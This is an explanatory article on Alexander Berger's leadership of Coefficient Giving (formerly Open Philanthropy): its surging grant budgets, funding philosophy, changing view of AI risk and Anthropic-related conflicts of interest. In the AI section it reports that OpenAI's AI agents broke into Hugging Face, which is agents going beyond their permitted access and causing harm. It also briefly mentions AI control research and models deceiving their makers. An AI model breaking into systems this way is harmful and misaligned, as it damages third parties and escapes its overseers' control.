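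Besides the FTX fraud, he had in mind the embarrassment over Wytham Abbey, a grand house near Oxford that Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for as a venue for people working on catastrophic risks. Berger was co-CEO at the time and did not object, because he saw no serious danger to Open Philanthropy itself. He later called this a mistake. Critics mocked the "effective altruist castle" as a symbol of hypocrisy, which hurt many people who had nothing to do with it. Open Philanthropy eventually asked the owner to sell.

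The new donors are another reason for distance from the movement. Tuna told the Associated Press that most of them do not belong to it (*Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). When Smith (2026) asked Berger about the label in September 2026, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said it has "a lot of baggage" and that no community has a monopoly on doing good well. He still shared the goal of using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible, and called it "pretty core" to the organisation.

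### A much larger budget

Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022, according to Coefficient Giving, and more than $750 million in 2023. The annual total passed $1 billion in 2025. *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*, a BusinessDay column from mid-2026, reported that Berger expected grants to grow by about half that year, which would have meant roughly $1.5 billion.

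By September that forecast was out of date. Smith reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, while Berger said in the same interview that it had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025. Taken literally, his remark means the total was already above $2 billion with four months of the year left. One of the figures may be imprecise, or the difference may come from how promised and paid money were counted.

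Much of the increase went through GiveWell. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's 2026 recommendations, and in July 2026 it raised the sum to $1 billion. It explained in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it expected much more money for global health soon, both from Good Ventures and from new donors. If others will fill many of the best funding gaps later, a dollar does more good now. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use more money. To spend faster, Coefficient Giving lowered its cost-effectiveness bar from about 2,000 to 1,000, the level it had used in 2022 and 2023. It acknowledged that the expected money depended on very volatile assets and might never arrive.

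Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving said it was now deferring to that wish more. Berger and Reid agreed on the increase but not on all the reasons for it. Berger thought GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants helped modestly to balance his own teams' riskier bets. Reid thought the cost-effectiveness bar already accounted for this. Coefficient Giving described the $1 billion as a "one-off surge", but the further commitments Reid announced in November average more than $1 billion a year for 2027 and 2028.

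The largest single grant so far came out of this expansion. On 24 August Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to hand out bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving provided $212 million of it, from Good Ventures, and GiveWell the other $64 million. The money will buy about 90 million nets for distribution between 2027 and 2029. Ten of the country's 26 provinces would otherwise have had no funding for net distribution in that period. GiveWell estimates that the grant will prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, mostly of young children, which works out at about $4,100 per death prevented.

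Published totals for the organisation's whole history differ in the donors and periods they cover. In November 2025 a press release from Coefficient Giving (2025) put the money directed since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Berger's essay gave the same figure for Tuna and Moskovitz's giving alone. Smith's figure of $7 billion, from ten months later, covers all donors. The couple's $4 billion, about $300 million from outside donors and the $2 billion or more spent in 2026 add up to at least $6.3 billion. Rounding and grants made at the end of 2025 could explain most of the remaining difference.

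### The last dollar or the whole problem

Berger has also begun to question how the organisation decides what to fund. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 annual letter, he described its traditional approach as "marginalist", meaning that staff try to make the last dollar in each fund do the same amount of good. If another dollar for malaria would do more good than another dollar for housing, they should move money to malaria until the two are equal.

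This works well when money is scarce and there is plenty to fund. But Berger noticed that many of the best grants had not existed until his staff created them, by finding a founder or in effect starting an organisation. Those grants were far above the bar but took a lot of staff time, which can be scarcer than money when budgets are growing this quickly.

Suppose a grantmaker can spend a month approving $5 million for existing groups that each do 10% more good per dollar than the bar requires. This gains the equivalent of $500,000 over grants that only just meet the bar. Or the grantmaker can spend the month helping to start a group that receives $1 million and, if it succeeds, does five times as much good per dollar as the bar requires. Success would gain $4 million and failure would lose the $1 million, so the new group is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 30%. Berger's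 argument therefore depends on how often such ventures succeed, and he gave examples but no success rate.

Berger uses the term "general manager", borrowed from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, for someone who treats an entire problem as their responsibility. One of his examples is Lewis Bollard, whom Open Philanthropy hired in 2015 to lead its work on farm animals. Bollard was only a couple of years out of law school, and Open Philanthropy worried publicly that he lacked experience. Berger credits the grants made by Bollard's team with improving the lives of billions of animals. Another example is Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who has taken the same approach to preventing engineered pandemics.

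Berger also worries that under the general manager's approach, a funder with its own plan for a problem may start to treat grantees as subcontractors and ignore what they know. Marginalists are less prone to this because they will fund any proposal that clears the bar, whoever thought of it. Berger wants his staff to combine a general manager's ambition with a marginalist's humility, but he offered no rule for this and expects the balance to vary by cause.

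He manages the organisation by relying on able people more than on procedures. He took the idea from Netflix, which tried to avoid adding rules as it grew by hiring better people. He planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, give junior staff more authority and shorten the review of low-risk grants. The slow start on lead gave him reason to worry about extra layers of management. He also feared that working with more donors would make the organisation too cautious to back unpopular causes.

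In September 2026 Coefficient Giving offered to pay for general managers outside its own organisation. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) invited proposals for "Launchpad Funds", each with one person accountable for solving a particular health or development problem. Applicants can seek $200,000 to $10 million to develop a plan, or $10 million to $50 million or more to begin work. Coefficient Giving will favour funds that could later absorb at least $100 million from other donors, because it wants the field to depend less on any single funder, including itself.

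## How did his view of AI risk change, and what has he done about it?

For most of his career, Berger left AI to Karnofsky's team, which funded AI safety, work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 annual letter, he recalled that he was glad his colleagues were doing this work, but at first doubted that it was as important as they thought or that grants could achieve as much. In 2021 he still worried that alarm about AI might have sped up the race to build it.

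The case for those grants did not depend on believing that powerful AI was near. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A decade later, Berger told Smith the reasoning had been that the probability was low, but the outcome would be so big that it deserved attention anyway.

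In March 2024, less than a year after becoming sole CEO, Berger counted AI safety among Open Philanthropy's successes. The Center for AI Safety, a grantee, had made headlines with a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other grantees had contributed to Britain's AI Safety Summit, a US executive order on AI, and a meeting of American and Chinese scientists about the risks. He described the role of his organisation's money in such events as "sometimes modest".

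Politics then turned against AI safety measures. By March 2025 Berger was reporting that California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before release. The US Senate had held well-publicised forums on AI without passing any significant law. France had changed the name of its follow-up to the safety summits to the AI Action Summit and made safety a minor topic.

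Berger had not predicted so much organised opposition. He wondered whether safety advocates had caused some of it, since the first version of the California bill had provoked thoughtful and influential opponents. He also thought the hostility of open-source advocates, who want developers to publish their models for anyone to use, had been damaging.

### What changed his mind

In the March 2026 letter, he admitted that people who expected artificial general intelligence soon had predicted events much more accurately than he had. Each January for several years, he had told himself that fast progress might well continue, while half expecting it to slow down. Progress stayed fast, and he now saw that as the default.

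Part of his evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures software tasks by how long they would take a person, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. That length had grown from seconds in 2020 to many hours by early 2026, and the growth seemed to be speeding up. Progress on an index of AI capabilities from Epoch AI, a research group, also showed no sign of slowing. Berger added that AI agents were doing large pieces of engineering on their own, such as writing a C compiler, and that new models were reaching benchmarks sooner than most expert forecasters had predicted.

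The forecasting record is probably the most persuasive piece of evidence, because the forecasters committed to their predictions in advance. Berger acknowledged that METR's measure was becoming less reliable just as it rose fastest, because the models could finish nearly all of its tasks. All of this evidence concerns the speed of AI progress, so someone could accept it all and still think that ordinary engineering will keep powerful AI safe. Berger himself had written a year earlier that he expected the most likely outcomes to be "profoundly positive".

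In a footnote, he cautioned that bubbles form when people expect a trend to continue because it has continued so far. Investors buy because prices have risen, and their buying pushes prices up further. Beliefs don't affect an AI model's test scores as directly, but investors fund the expensive chips that produce the next model because they expect progress, so a loss of confidence could slow the technology.

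By September Berger was less guarded. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Berger told Smith that the early bets had "aged really well" and that his colleagues' old predictions were now coming true. In March he had credited them with judging the pace correctly, and now he credited them with foreseeing the dangers too. The break-in is decent evidence that AI agents can work together on an attack that does real damage, but much weaker evidence for the extinction-level disasters that most worried Karnofsky's team.

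### Playing catch-up

His spending on AI risk had lagged behind his views. A commenter on his March 2024 post estimated that Open Philanthropy was putting at most $150 million a year into AI risk, less than 1% of the $20 billion or more it could in principle spend. Open Philanthropy replied that it lacked the staff to give more.

A year later Berger conceded that spending on technical research had been "too slow" in 2024. He had struggled to hire senior people, and a search for an outside expert to run the programme failed. Results from earlier grants had been disappointing, and his organisation was slow to notice that better AI was making new research possible. Researchers working with weak models had mostly been limited to theorising about how a powerful system might deceive its makers, but stronger models let them test such predictions and try out remedies. He also admitted that nobody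 at Open Philanthropy had clearly been in charge of information security, such as stopping thieves from copying a company's models.

Peter Favaloro, who had worked with Berger on valuing a year of healthy life, took over the technical safety grants in late 2024. His team published a detailed call for proposals and planned to spend at least $40 million on it. A faster approval process for that call helped the team make more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024.

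A broader count, which adds security and field-building (training people and starting organisations), rose from $168 million to $351 million over the same period. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says this total is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, matching that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations. In August alone the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not grow much in 2026, because helping to start new groups takes so much staff time. But the organisation then made its largest AI safety grant up to that point, $160 million, to a new group, Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads.

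Speed became a goal in itself. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wanted to set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him 12 days after the first conversation. Approving grants this quickly is sensible if a bad grant can only waste money. But Berger used to worry that work meant to reduce a risk can increase it, and a second approver might catch such a grant.

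Claire Zabel now leads a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years. The other AI teams hedge across faster and slower scenarios. Berger describes the overall approach as diversified rather than based on one theory of how to make AI go well.

He had fewer people to work on such a theory after Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, three of his longest-serving AI strategy staff, left in 2025. Berger was sorry to lose them but thought it a good sign that research groups such as METR and Forethought could now host that work. But he noted that a good theoretical paper on using AI to do safety research is a long way from a plan for what to fund. In March 2026 he called rebuilding the research team a "potential priority". By then his organisation had already tripled its technical grants.

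Recruiting is hard because some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company and think they would do about as much good there. Berger said he would not match those salaries but was considering raising pay.

### From five fellows to a hundred

Berger's favourite example of patient funding is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which trains people to do AI safety research. In 2019 it was a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who thought software engineers needed a summer programme to prepare them for the field. Open Philanthropy first gave it a grant of $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff.

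MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each and accepts 4–7% of applicants. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. According to Berger, they make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes.

The growth is impressive, and paying for training made sense when, as Berger recalls, the field was short of both people and clear plans. The programme's effect on its alumni is harder to judge. It has so few places that it can choose people who are already talented and determined, and many of them might have found safety jobs anyway. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test than counting how many have jobs. Berger also picked this case from hundreds of grants because it went well, and he disclosed in the letter that his wife had joined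 the staff of MATS in December 2025.

### Safeguards before laws

Berger thinks philanthropists have a natural role in making AI safer, because governments move too slowly and companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Donors can pay for expertise and testing before a government is ready to regulate, and regulators can later hire the people who learned the work. Governments in several countries have set up AI safety institutes, but he said the institutes had struggled to keep staff.

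His example is Redwood Research, a technical laboratory that Coefficient Giving helped to start and gave $36 million in November 2025. Redwood works partly on "AI control", ways to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked Redwood and one other outside group to analyse what its agents had done. Berger told Smith that this kind of capacity clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. His staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

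The example supports him on expertise, because somebody had to be ready to investigate and Redwood was. It also shows a limit to what donors can do. OpenAI chose to let the investigators in, and only a law can make a less willing company do the same. Philanthropy may also make it harder for governments to hire, because Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent, and the public institutes are looking for the same people.

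### Critics and the Anthropic connection

Other critics object to the funding itself. Some people in the AI industry think it spreads overblown fears about AI. In September 2026, Kevin Bass, a commentator on X, argued that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of stock in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and gives grants to METR, which evaluates those models, and to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI (Bass, 2026). He claimed that all of these groups need Anthropic to succeed. In his view, a rising stock price gives them more money to warn the public, and the warnings create demand for regulation that the same circle of people will help to run.

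Bass's argument is about incentives, which don't show that anyone has distorted a finding. The stock also can't explain why the grants began, because Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015, years before Anthropic existed. But a group that assesses Anthropic and depends on money that grows with Anthropic's share price has a conflict of interest, regardless of anyone's original motives or how honest its staff are.

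It is also unclear who holds Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The spokesperson did not disclose which nonprofit. Bass says it was Good Ventures' own foundation. If so, the couple can't spend the gains on themselves, but their grantees still benefit.

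Berger had addressed part of this eleven days before Bass's post, when Smith told him that people saw his organisation as the "Anthropic Foundation" and he replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He did not think Coefficient Giving had the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He added that it shared notes and several interests with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired away his colleague Jacob Trefethen. This is a fair answer to a charge of favouritism, but he did not address where the money comes from.

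In 2017, when Karnofsky was in charge, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. A grant to a nonprofit brings influence but no shares, so Open Philanthropy did not profit from OpenAI's later success in the way that Good Ventures may have profited from Anthropic's.

### Money from AI fortunes

Much larger sums may be coming. Berger told Smith that if OpenAI and Anthropic both listed their shares and the new donors gave away 10% of their assets each year, American philanthropy would gain about $40 billion annually. OpenAI was still planning its listing at that point. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

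*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines how much of Anthropic's promised giving is firm. About half of the staff take part in a donation scheme in which the company adds one or three shares for each share they pledge, depending on how long they have worked there. An estimate at $95 a share put the staff pledges at about $23 billion and the matching shares at $53 billion. Giving away a tenth of that total each year would come to $7.6 billion, nearly four times what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026. The seven founders have also promised 80% of their shares, but Anthropic's filing describes those pledges as revocable and not legally binding.

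Little of this can reach charities yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. In July Berger said that the amount going through Coefficient Giving "might grow a lot" but that he did not expect it to dominate. In September he said he had basically no idea how much it would be, since the donors at Anthropic are individuals who will decide for themselves.

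Coefficient Giving has acted on one source of conflict, the shares it can end up owning when it invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 it adopted a policy of donating any such shares directly to a bed-net charity so that its work on AI policy stays credibly independent, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in these companies.

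The policy removes the temptation for Coefficient Giving to support a rule that would make its own shares more valuable. It still has some indirect interest, because the Against Malaria Foundation is also one of its biggest grantees. If donated shares brought the charity $50 million, Coefficient Giving could cut its own grants by that amount and spend the savings elsewhere. But the charity has said it could use $4–5 billion over six years, so the shares might pay for more nets instead.

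The policy does not cover the stake Moskovitz and Tuna already had in Anthropic, or donations from people who made their money at AI companies. These are far larger than anything Coefficient Giving is likely to earn from its own investments. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

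That dependence would matter most in a crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that Moskovitz was among the funders heavily exposed to AI. One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI had stalled. That could be true of the AI grants, but it does not apply to the bed nets, which Coefficient Giving is also funding faster because it expects much more money soon.
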